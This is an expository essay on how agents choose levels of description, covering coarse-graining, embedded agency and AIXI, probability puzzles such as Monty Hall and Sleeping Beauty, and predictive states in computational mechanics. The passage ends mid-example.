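# Levels of description in modelling what an agent observes and how it reasons

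## What a level of description is

A level of description is a set of variables, with their possible values, used to describe a system. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, or by the position and velocity of every molecule. Any agent (a person, an animal or a machine) that has to observe, remember and plan makes a similar choice about how to describe its world. A fuller description leaves out less but takes more room to store and more work to use.

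In two stories, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges takes the idea of a full record to its extreme. One of them, *Funes the Memorious* (1942), is about Funes, a young Uruguayan who falls from a horse and afterwards remembers everything he perceives. Recalling one day takes him another whole day. It troubles him that a dog seen from the side at 3.14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front a minute later. The narrator doubts that Funes can really think, because "To think is to forget differences". *"Funes the Memorious" and Other Cases of Extraordinary Memory*, by the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, compares the story with the real case of Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for more than thirty years. Luria never found a limit to Shereshevskii's memory and called him "quite inept at logical organization". One case proves little about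 memory and thought in general, though William James had already written in 1890 that a person who remembered everything would usually be as badly off as one who remembered nothing.

The other story, Borges's *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), describes an empire whose cartographers make a map as large as the empire, matching it point for point. Later generations find the map useless and leave it to the weather. A traveller following a road across such a map would have to walk as far as on the road itself.

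### Histories and coarse-grainings

The theory of agents starts with a very detailed description. An agent is any system that takes in observations and puts out actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the usual set-up, in which the agent chooses an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well things are going. The history is the complete sequence so far, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots$, and a policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. Two histories that differ in one pixel of the first camera frame count as different, and a policy may respond to them differently at every later step.

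Such a record grows fast. A delivery robot's camera might produce frames of 640 by 480 pixels, each pixel with three colour values between 0 and 255. One frame is then 921,600 numbers, or about 7.4 million bits. At ten frames a second, an hour of history is about 33 gigabytes, and very little of it is relevant to whether the robot can get through the next doorway.

The same frame could also be described in terms of objects, as a door standing at 70 degrees, a chair two metres away and a person behind the chair. For getting through the doorway, a single variable might be enough, with the values "open", "shut" and "not in view" (the last because the variable needs a value for every frame). Each of these steps is a coarse-graining, a many-to-one map from detailed states to fewer summary states. If $X$ is the set of possible frames and $Y$ the set of summaries, the map $f: X \to Y$ sorts the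 frames into classes. Someone who sees only the summary cannot tell apart two frames $x$ and $x'$ for which $f(x) = f(x')$, such as two frames that both show the door open, one with the light on and one with it off.

Some coarse-grainings can't be ranked against each other. The object list leaves out more than the pixels do, and "door open" leaves out more than the object list. But "door open" and "light on" both summarise the same frame, and neither determines the other, so neither is the higher level. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Representations*, accordingly treats levels of abstraction as a partial ordering. An abstraction is a coarse-graining chosen because it keeps what matters for a stated purpose, together with rules for how its variables change. "Door open" becomes an abstraction once it has a rule such as "a push opens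 a shut door nine times in ten".

The textbook also explains why the choice of level is hard. A high-level description is easier for people to specify and understand, while a low-level one can predict more accurately and may include details needed to solve the problem. But low-level plans have more steps and more alternatives to consider, and some details may be unavailable, such as how slippery the floor will be when the delivery robot crosses it.

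Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) discuss in *AI in a vat* how much detail a simulated world needs for testing a robot. One could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but the simulation would cover regions the robot can never reach, at a resolution that makes no difference to it. They instead want a world model, which is a set of states, with rules for how they change, that reproduces how an agent's actions lead to its observations. They argue that an ideal world model depends only on the possible actions, the possible outcomes and the statistical relation between the two. They prove that using the complete history as the state always gives such a model, which they compare to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

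### Losing detail and changing vocabulary

People often don't distinguish between losing detail and changing vocabulary when they speak of moving to a "higher level". Shrinking the robot's frame to 64 by 48 pixels loses detail but still describes the frame in pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites the full frame as a sum of wave patterns, which changes the vocabulary without losing detail, because the transform can be reversed to recover the original pixels. Describing the frame as "door open" does both. An astronomically long list of every frame that shows an open door would sort frames into the same classes as "door open" while still using the vocabulary of pixels.

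A change of vocabulary can make reasoning much easier or much harder even when it loses no information. Funes invents a number system that gives every number its own arbitrary name, so it preserves all the detail. But in a passage that NYU's *Funes the Memorious (Funes el Memorioso)* quotes, the narrator tells him that the system is "precisely the contrary of a system of enumeration". A schoolchild can add to 365 column by column because the numeral shows three hundreds, six tens and five units, which an arbitrary name would not show.

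A description can belong to the agent or to someone studying it. A robot's variable "door open" is part of the robot's description of its world. An engineer who says the robot thinks the door is open is describing the robot, and can be right even if the door is shut. The engineer also has a choice of levels. One can describe an agent by its physics, its chemistry or, if it has a brain, its neurons. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* adds two levels that apply to both people and machines: a symbol level, which covers the agent's internal reasoning steps, and a knowledge level, which covers what the agent believes and wants but not how it reasons. The textbook's standard for an agent's own models of the world is usefulness rather than correctness. That standard is inadequate for an engineer who wants to know what is going on inside the robot, because a robot might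 behave as if it kept track of the door without storing anything that corresponds to "open".

### Why an agent cannot hold a complete model of its world

An agent that is part of its world cannot avoid these choices by modelling everything, however large its memory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold the entire game, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. An accurate and detailed model of that world would have to include her, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head", as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the same work, puts it. She is also smaller than the world, so she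 cannot store such a model.

Suppose a finite world consists of an agent's memory, which holds $n$ bits, and everything else, which holds $m$ bits. The world then has $2^{n+m}$ possible states, but the memory has only $2^n$. If $m$ is at least 1, some different states of the world must correspond to the same state of memory, so the memory holds at best a coarse-graining of the world.

The argument depends on the memory being finite. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, recounts how the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England on English soil. The map has to include a map of itself, which has to include another, and so on without end. Royce drew on Georg Cantor's mathematics, in which a part of an infinite set can match the whole one to one, as the odd numbers match all the whole numbers. He held that an infinitely divisible map could therefore contain its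 own perfect image, which a finite memory cannot do.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit for agents that learn. Their agent is a pattern inside a larger computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Because the agent occupies finitely many cells, it cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs, however large its designers make it.

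A fair objection is that a complete model need not be a complete inventory. The rule of the Game of Life, for example, fits in a few sentences. MIRI grants that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions exactly. Such an agent would still not know most of the consequences. In the Game of Life, the colour of one cell depends on 9 cells one step earlier, 25 cells two steps earlier and 40,401 cells a hundred steps earlier. Doubt about what one's own beliefs imply is called logical uncertainty, and standard Bayesian reasoning makes no room for it because it assumes a reasoner who already knows all the implications. More memory would not solve every problem either. MIRI gives the example of a map of a road still under construction, which will be inaccurate whatever the mapmaker draws, because the builders will see the map and then build so as to prove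 it wrong.

### AIXI, an agent with no need to simplify

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step $k$, for a lifetime of $m$ steps, in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

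The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions. The last sum covers only the programs that reproduce the observations and rewards in question, including those already in the history. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums choose the best action at each future step and average over the observations and rewards that might follow.

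AIXI conditions on its whole history without summarising it, so a single wrong pixel in the first frame is enough to eliminate a program. The search alone is infeasible for long lifetimes. With four actions and two possible responses, looking ten steps ahead already means considering $8^{10}$ futures, more than a billion. The sum over programs is a worse obstacle, because no algorithm computes it exactly. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have reached it. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable in general, partly because it is difficult to detect an exact tie between two actions. A version that only has to come within a small margin of the best, under a revised definition of value, is limit-computable. *From AGI to ASI*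 (2026), a recent account of the theory, still treats incomputability as the central issue, presenting AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that is itself incomputable.

AIXI differs from Emmy in more than computing power. The standard guarantees for AIXI assume that the true world is among the candidates it considers, but AIXI is not simple enough to be one of those candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the guarantees therefore no longer apply if the world contains a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews several attempts to put AIXI inside its world, including one based on "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device. That version still needs unlimited computation. A bounded reasoner, an agent whose limited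 memory, time or computing power changes how it should reason, has to decide what to leave out.

### Hidden states and bits

Modellers usually replace the history with a smaller description, the state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is in some state $s$, the agent sees that state, and its action $a$ leads to a reward and, with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, to the next state $s'$. Given the present state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. For example, a robot can discard earlier frames if it sees perfectly whether the door is shut and knows that a push opens it nine times in ten.

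In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. Suppose the robot's camera software reports the door correctly eight times in ten, with independent errors, and that open and shut are equally likely beforehand. One report of "open" makes the probability that the door is open 0.8, and a second raises it to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, about 0.94, so the robot has a reason to remember earlier reports. Hidden state also makes planning much harder. Leike and Hutter cite results that planning in an MDP can be done in time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas planning in a POMDP is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent inside its world faces a POMDP with infinitely many states if it interacts with the rest of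 the world only through its inputs and outputs.

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory in 1948, measures the uncertainty about a variable $X$ in bits: $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information is how much learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ on average: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains. If a friend looks at a fair coin and always reports it correctly, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. A report that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits, and a guess made without looking carries none.

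Both quantities apply to coarse-graining. If you toss two fair coins and write down only the number of heads, you lose half a bit, because the full record has an entropy of 2 bits and the count has 1.5. The lost information is which coin came up heads when only one did. Giving the four outcomes arbitrary names, as Funes might, would keep both bits. The missing half bit is worth nothing in a bet on the number of heads, but in a bet on the first coin, the full record gives the one bit needed to settle it and the count gives only half a bit.

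## When a coarse description of the evidence misleads

Someone who knows only how many heads came up in two tosses is less certain about the first toss than someone with the full record, but isn't necessarily mistaken about it. A coarse description can mislead when a reasoner knows more than it contains but updates on it alone. Her probabilities can then be wrong even though the description is true.

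*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a friend throws a fair die, looks at it, and truthfully tells you that the result is in the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. The friend's only other possible report is {3, 4, 5, 6}, and a coin toss decides between the two whenever the die shows 3 or 4. In 6,000 throws, you would expect 3,000 reports of {1, 2, 3, 4}. The die would show a 3 about 1,000 times, and the friend would report {1, 2, 3, 4} on about 500 of those throws. The probability of a 3 given that report is therefore 500 in 3,000, or 1/6. The obvious answer of 1/4 is too high because it treats the four results as equally likely, when the friend always gives this report after a 1 or 2 but only half the time after a 3 or 4.

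A reasoner should base her probabilities on everything she knows, not on a selected part of it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this the requirement of total evidence. The statistician Radford Neal gives a simple reason for it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Conditioning on evidence means discarding the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Including irrelevant information is always safe, because conditioning on it changes nothing. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather may leave out the name of her kindergarten teacher only because it would make no difference. A bounded reasoner can't include everything, so she needs to know when a coarser description of her evidence gives the same answer.

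### Monty Hall at two levels

The best-known case is the Monty Hall puzzle, which Marilyn vos Savant made famous in her *Parade* magazine column. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. You pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to show a goat. He opens door 3. Should you switch to door 2?

The simplest description has three states, one for each position of the car. Seeing a goat behind door 3 rules out that door and leaves doors 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, so switching seems to offer no advantage.

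A finer description pairs the position of the car with the door the host opens. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either, and we assume he chooses by tossing a coin.

| Car | Host opens | Probability at the start | Probability after he opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
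| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

At this level your door has probability 1/3 and you should switch. The first calculation went wrong by conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3", which is true in the first three rows of the table. This keeps the first row, in which the host opened door 2, even though you watched him open door 3. No set of car positions corresponds to "the host opened door 3", so someone who works with car positions alone has to substitute a weaker statement.

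Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call the set of car positions the naive space and the set of pairs the sophisticated space. The sophisticated space requires an assumption about the host's habits, which the story leaves open. If he opens door 3 with probability $p$ when the car is behind door 1, then after he opens it your door has probability

$$\frac{p/3}{p/3 + 1/3} = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

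A host who tosses a coin has $p = 1/2$, so the probability that the car is behind your door is 1/3. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can has $p = 1$, which makes the probability 1/2. A host who avoids door 3 whenever he can has $p = 0$, which makes it 0, because he would open door 3 only if the car were behind door 2. The probability is never above 1/2, so switching never lowers your chance of winning.

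For the host with $p = 1$, the naive calculation is right when he opens door 3 but wrong when he opens door 2, because the car is then certainly behind door 3 and the calculation still gives 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove the corresponding result for an older puzzle, in which a jailer tells one of three prisoners the name of another who will be executed. However the jailer chooses which name to give, naive conditioning can't be right for both of his possible answers.

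### When the simpler description is safe

The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin found the condition under which naive conditioning works, and it bears the name coarsening at random. Treat a report as the set $U$ of states that it leaves open. The condition is that $P(\text{report } U \mid w)$ has the same value for every state $w$ in $U$ that has a positive probability. In words, the report must be equally likely in every state it leaves open. By Bayes' rule,

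$$P(w \mid \text{report } U) = \frac{P(\text{report } U \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(\text{report } U)}.$$

If the first factor in the numerator is the same for every $w$ in $U$, it only rescales the probabilities, and the result is the same as discarding the states outside $U$. In Monty Hall, the report tells us that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The host makes this report with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so the condition fails.

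Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is. He tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, opens door 3, and happens to reveal a goat. The probability that he would open door 3 and reveal a goat was 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The condition therefore holds, the naive answer of 1/2 is correct, and switching gains nothing. The contestant sees the same door and the same goat in both versions, so she can't tell from what she sees which calculation to use.

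Grünwald and Halpern then show that the condition rarely holds. It is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap. A questionnaire that asks for a person's decade of birth meets this requirement, because each birth date fits exactly one answer. If there are two possible reports and they overlap, the condition can hold only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In Monty Hall the overlap is the door the contestant picked, so she would have to be certain whether the prize was behind that door before the host did anything. With three reports the condition can hold in a few further cases, such as when exactly two of the three are true in every situation and each true one is reported half the time.

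Statisticians nevertheless rely on the condition, because some common ways of collecting data satisfy it. One is to choose a sensor at random, without regard to the state of the world, and report its reading. Each sensor sorts the states into classes that don't overlap. The forgetful host does this, since his coin toss in effect chooses between testing door 2 and testing door 3. A host who knows where the car is does not, because the car's position influences which door he tests.

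In drug trials, some patients usually drop out before the final measurement, and researchers may want to estimate the drug's effect on everyone from the patients who stayed. They can do this if dropping out is unrelated to the effect. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real trial in which physicians judged the drug's effect on dropouts to be very different from its effect on those who stayed. They also cite a proof by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that, with finitely many possible observations, the observations alone can never refute the assumption that dropping out is unrelated to the effect. Researchers therefore need some knowledge of why patients leave to judge whether it holds.

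The finer description isn't always available either. In the Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier is lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half, each divided into two areas. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular area of it, and then the radio fails. To build a sophisticated space, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said and the circumstances in which they would have said it. She would probably not have thought to make one before the message arrived.

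When the source's habits are unknown, van Ommen and colleagues propose choosing probabilities that limit the expected loss under the worst possible habits. For Monty Hall, this gives 1/3 for the chosen door and 2/3 for the other. In the die example, it gives 1/6 for a 3 and 1/3 for a 1. These probabilities protect against a bad guess about the source, but they need not match the frequencies that a particular source produces. In some games, they also depend on the scoring rule for predictions.

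### Conditioning on everything you remember

The principle of total evidence is harder to apply when some of the evidence is about who or where the reasoner is. Philosophers call such information indexical. "I have a cold" is indexical, unlike "someone in this building has a cold." Neal proposes full non-indexical conditioning, in which you condition on the fact that someone with all your memories exists and ignore the further fact that this person is you.

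He illustrates it with an experiment that has an unknown number of subjects, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. You are one of them. Each subject goes alone into a room, tosses a fair coin three times and writes down the results. You write HTT. How many subjects are there?

Neal argues against conditioning on "someone recorded HTT". With $n$ subjects this has probability $1-(7/8)^n$, and the resulting probabilities for the number of subjects run from 0.0093 for one to 0.0690 for twenty. He objects that you were bound to record some sequence, so it shouldn't matter that it was HTT, and that your being recruited at all should favour large experiments more strongly than these probabilities do.

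But you know that a subject with your age, hair colour, schooling and tastes recorded HTT, which is much more specific than knowing that someone did. Let $\epsilon$ be the tiny probability that any given subject matches you in all these respects. The probability that one of $n$ subjects matches you and records HTT is then very nearly $n\epsilon/8$. The factor $\epsilon/8$ cancels, and since the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, the probability that there are $n$ subjects is $n/210$, which runs from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.0952 for 20. Neal gets the same answer from the indexical fact that you were among those recruited from a larger pool of possible subjects.

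The coarse description misleads because it is too likely to be true. With twelve subjects, the probability that someone records HTT is already 0.80, so adding subjects can't raise it much. When a description is specific enough that it almost certainly fits at most one subject, the probability that someone fits it keeps growing in proportion to the number of subjects.

Cosmologists face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a big enough universe, for every possible misleading measurement, some observer will have made it by accident. "Someone measured this value" is then almost certain on any theory, and no measurement could count as evidence. Neal's rule avoids this because a particular observer's complete memories, including the measurement, remain very improbable. The rule fails if the universe is so large that it probably contains several observers with exactly the same memories, and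 Neal restricts his argument to theories in which the universe is smaller than that.

### Sleeping Beauty

Neal's most disputed application is to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to a wide audience in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Beauty knows the plan, but on waking she can't tell which day it is. The problem is to decide what probability she should then give to heads.

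Halfers answer 1/2, because that was the right probability on Sunday and Beauty already knew then that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because only a third of the wakings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

Neal arrives at 1/3 by describing the waking in more detail. A fly might crawl up the wall on one day and down it on the other, and Beauty's heart rate and passing thoughts will differ too. The exact experience she is having has two chances to occur if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads.

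A short calculation shows how the answer depends on the amount of detail. Suppose each waking independently has probability $q$ of containing a given experience $E$. After heads, $E$ occurs at some point with probability $q$. After tails, it occurs at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$. Neal's rule then gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid E) = \frac{q}{q + 2q - q^2} = \frac{1}{3-q}.$$

If all wakings are alike, $q$ is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If they differ only in the result of a coin Beauty tosses when she wakes, $q$ is 1/2 and the answer is 0.4. If her experience is as rich as a real person's, $q$ is tiny and the answer is almost exactly 1/3. The same rule therefore gives the halfers' answer when the waking is described coarsely and the thirders' answer when it is described in fine detail.

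A variant with coloured paper makes the effect easier to see. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, takes it from the philosopher Darren Bradley, who calls it Technicolour Beauty. Soon after each waking, the experimenters show Beauty a piece of paper. After tails, it is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday. After heads, a second fair coin decides the colour on Monday. If the colour is the only detail, a waking with red paper is certain after tails and has probability 1/2 after heads. The same is true of blue, so Neal's rule gives heads a probability of 1/3 whichever colour she sees. (The formula above doesn't apply, because after tails the two colours are not independent.)

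### The objection from irrelevant detail

The colour of the paper seems to have nothing to do with whether the first coin landed heads. Yet if Beauty has noticed nothing else, Neal's rule gives her a probability of 1/2 for heads before she sees the paper and 1/3 afterwards, whichever colour it is. She also knows this in advance, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the paper before moving to 1/3.

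In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2023) turn this thought into a general requirement. If you would give a claim the same probability whether you learned that some condition holds or that it doesn't, you should give it that probability now. They argue against halving, including a halfers' rule called compartmentalized conditioning. Someone who follows this rule first updates on facts about what the world contains, then divides the probability among the places in the world where she might be. The first step has the same form as Neal's rule, so their objection seems to apply to him too.

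In their example, Beauty wakes on both days, again without any memory of the day before, and looks at a screen. The experimenters have tossed two fair coins, numbered 1 and 2. If a coin landed heads, its number appears on one of the two days, chosen at random; if it landed tails, its number never appears. When the screen is blank, compartmentalized conditioning gives a probability of 3/7 that coin 1 landed heads, because a blank screen on at least one day is certain if coin 1 landed tails but has probability 3/4 if it landed heads. When the screen shows only the number 2, the probability is 1/3. Since the coins are independent, Button and colleagues call it absurd that news about coin 2 should change the probability for coin 1.

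Neal's main defence is that real experience always contains more detail than these examples assume. Beauty will have noticed many things before anyone shows her any paper, so her credence is already very close to 1/3 and the colour doesn't change it. In the screen example, adding enough independent detail to each day likewise makes both answers about coin 1 equal 1/3. Neal thinks that assuming Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly the same turns a mildly fantastic story into one that is "arguably impossible in principle".

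That leaves the change from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, which Beauty can also foresee. Neal answers that halfers face a result at least as strange. Suppose Beauty can take a bet at each waking that wins 2 dollars on tails and loses 3 dollars on heads. On Sunday she will want her later self to accept, because tails would bring 4 dollars over two wakings and heads would cost 3. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, she will refuse the bet, abandoning a good plan without learning anything that counts against it.

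He also changes the story to remove the memory loss. A sailor visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin, and on tails he has a child with each of them. On heads he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he has not yet read. You are his child, and you don't know whether he has another. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If you later find that your city comes first in the book, your birth was certain either way and the probability goes back to 1/2, just as it would for Beauty on learning that it is Monday. Neal concludes that the puzzle is not really about how to update beliefs over time. The Beauties who wake on Monday and Tuesday are related to the Beauty of Sunday much as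 the children are to the sailor.

These replies are strong for people, but they don't answer the objection for a simpler reasoner. Suppose a robot woke with no memory and had one sensor, equally likely to read "open" or "shut". Neal's rule would give it a probability of 1/2 before the reading and 0.4 after it, whatever the reading was. Thirders who weight each hypothesis by the number of wakings get 1/3 throughout, but they rely on the indexical assumptions that Neal wanted to avoid.

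Both kinds of thirder face another problem. Suppose one cosmological theory implies ten trillion intelligent species and an otherwise equally plausible theory implies ten. Weighting the theories by their number of observers makes the first a trillion times more probable, and almost no experiment could overturn that. Neal accepts this conclusion when the theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of the same size. When they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion.

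### The case for one half

The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2 by arguing that only new relevant evidence should change a probability, and that Beauty gets none by waking up. Bradley's more recent defence uses the idea behind Monty Hall, that a reasoner should take account of how an observation reached her. As Wilson reconstructs it, Beauty learns that there was a waking with red paper through a process that picks out one of her wakings at random. After tails, she is equally likely to be in the red waking or the blue one, and after heads the paper is also equally likely to be red or blue. Red therefore has probability 1/2 either way, so seeing it should not change her probability for heads.

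Bradley applies the same reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. If "someone saw this outcome" were all the evidence, any observation would support the interpretation. Wilson agrees with Bradley about quantum mechanics but not about Beauty, because the quantum case has no equivalent of the chance toss that settles how often she wakes. Bradley's argument also doesn't fully defend 1/2, because it shows only that the colour is irrelevant, and a thirder who already held 1/3 before seeing the paper can agree with that.

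Lewis's position is awkward because if Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, ordinary conditioning raises this to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Neal calls this ridiculous, since she is then in the same position as anyone who has slept well and has to guess the result of a fair toss. Other halfers, known as double halfers, keep the probability at 1/2 after she learns the day, so they have to give up ordinary conditioning at that point.

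Button and colleagues add a statistical argument against both groups. Suppose their screen covers 40,000 coins instead of two. On either day about 10,000 numbers appear and about 30,000 are missing, and about 10,000 of the missing coins landed heads. If someone picked a coin at random beforehand and its number is missing, the probability that it landed heads should be about 1/3. They then argue that neither removing the other coins nor letting Beauty sleep through the day on which she would have seen the number makes a relevant difference. Halfers can dispute either step, and those who use compartmentalized conditioning dispute the first.

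*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) offers a new argument against Lewis's position. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin landed, and can't tell which day it is. While dreaming she has learned nothing about the coin, so by Lewis's own principle she should give heads 1/2. Some of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule that possibility out, so her probability for heads drops below 1/2. If she had split her probability equally between the days, it drops to exactly 1/3.

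A halfer can reply that the dream changes the problem. Ackermans answers that dreams of this kind contain no evidence about the coin, so Beauty has the same relevant evidence on waking whether or not she dreams. The reply therefore implies that two people with the same evidence may have to assign different probabilities. This counts against the reply, though a halfer who thinks that memory loss puts the case outside the normal rules might accept it.

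In 2025 Wolfgang Schwarz made an argument of that sort, holding that Beauty should choose on Sunday the probability that will make her most accurate afterwards. After tails there are two later occasions on which she can be accurate or inaccurate. In his version of the story, adding her accuracy on both occasions gives tails extra weight and leads to 1/3, while averaging it leads to 1/2. Schwarz prefers the average. Ackermans shows that this rule depends on details that shouldn't matter. It gives 1/2 if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after tails, 1/3 if they erase her memory of Monday in any case, and 3/7 if they erase it after every waking. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. It then gives 1/2 in all three versions, but its answer still changes if Beauty has been dreaming.

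## Shortening the record without losing predictions

Neal's rule tells a reasoner to condition on everything she remembers, so she has to remember it all. An agent can often discard most of its history and still predict the future as well as before, because many different histories lead to the same predictions. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same predictive state if

$$P(o_t \ldots o_{t+k} \mid h,\, a_t \ldots a_{t+k}) = P(o_t \ldots o_{t+k} \mid h',\, a_t \ldots a_{t+k})$$

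for every length $k$, every sequence of future actions and every sequence of future observations. In words, whatever the agent goes on to do, it should expect the same results after one history as after the other. If two of the delivery robot's histories differ by one pixel in the first frame, they belong together unless that pixel affects the probability of something the robot could later see.

The agent can update its predictive state from the old state, the latest action and the latest observation, without going back to the full record. This works because two histories that give the same predictions for every possible future still do so after the same action and observation are added to both.

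### From 144 histories to two states

The simplest examples involve no actions. In one, a source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 0, and always emits 0 after a 1. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits, it can produce only the 144 that never have two 1s in a row. The probabilities of future digits depend only on the last digit, so these 144 histories fall into two predictive states, one containing the 89 that end in 0 and the other the 55 that end in 1.

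In the long run one digit in three is a 1, so the predictive state has an entropy of 0.918 bits. A ten-digit history has an entropy of 6.918 bits, with 0.918 from the first digit and an average of two thirds of a bit from each of the other nine. An agent that remembers only the last digit therefore discards 6 bits without predicting any worse. After a hundred digits it would have discarded 66 bits.

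James Crutchfield and Karl Young published the idea in 1989 for sources like this one, which an observer watches but does not act on. It became the basis of a field called computational mechanics, which treats the predictive states as the states of a small machine, the ε-machine, that emits a symbol and moves to its next state. A long exposition of the field, *Computational Mechanics*, describes how to find the states. One first groups histories by the probabilities they give for the next symbol, then splits the groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. In the example above, the first step is enough.

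The same work proves that no summary of the past can leave less uncertainty about the future than the whole past does. Predictive states reach this limit with the least memory. A summary that predicts as well as the full history can't merge two histories with different predictions, so each of its classes must lie inside a single predictive state. It therefore makes every distinction that the predictive states make, and perhaps others that don't help prediction. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) states that the ε-machine stores less information than any other optimal model. *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* calls it a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the relevant information in the data and as little else as possible.

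Papers in this field usually call predictive states "causal states", a name that can mislead. *Computational Mechanics* says it uses causality only in an extremely weak sense, in which a state "causes" whatever regularly follows it. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different conditions only if the observer sees the whole system. Otherwise they may be only good predictors, as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

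In 2001, Michael Littman and Richard Sutton developed a version for agents that act, which they called predictive representations of state. It describes a history by the answers to a set of tests. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues explain in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) that a test specifies a sequence of future actions and a sequence of observations, and its answer is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. An example is "If the robot pushes twice, how likely is it to see the door shut and then open?" In practice, researchers choose a finite set of core tests and calculate the answers to the others from them. Two histories are in the same predictive state if they give the same answers to all tests. The definition uses only actions and observations, so an agent could in principle estimate its predictive states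 from experience without first guessing what produces its observations.

### A two-state world with infinitely many predictive states

A simple world can require a lot of memory to predict. Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. In A, it emits 0 and then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to A, also with equal probability. The observer knows these rules but sees only the digits, not the states.

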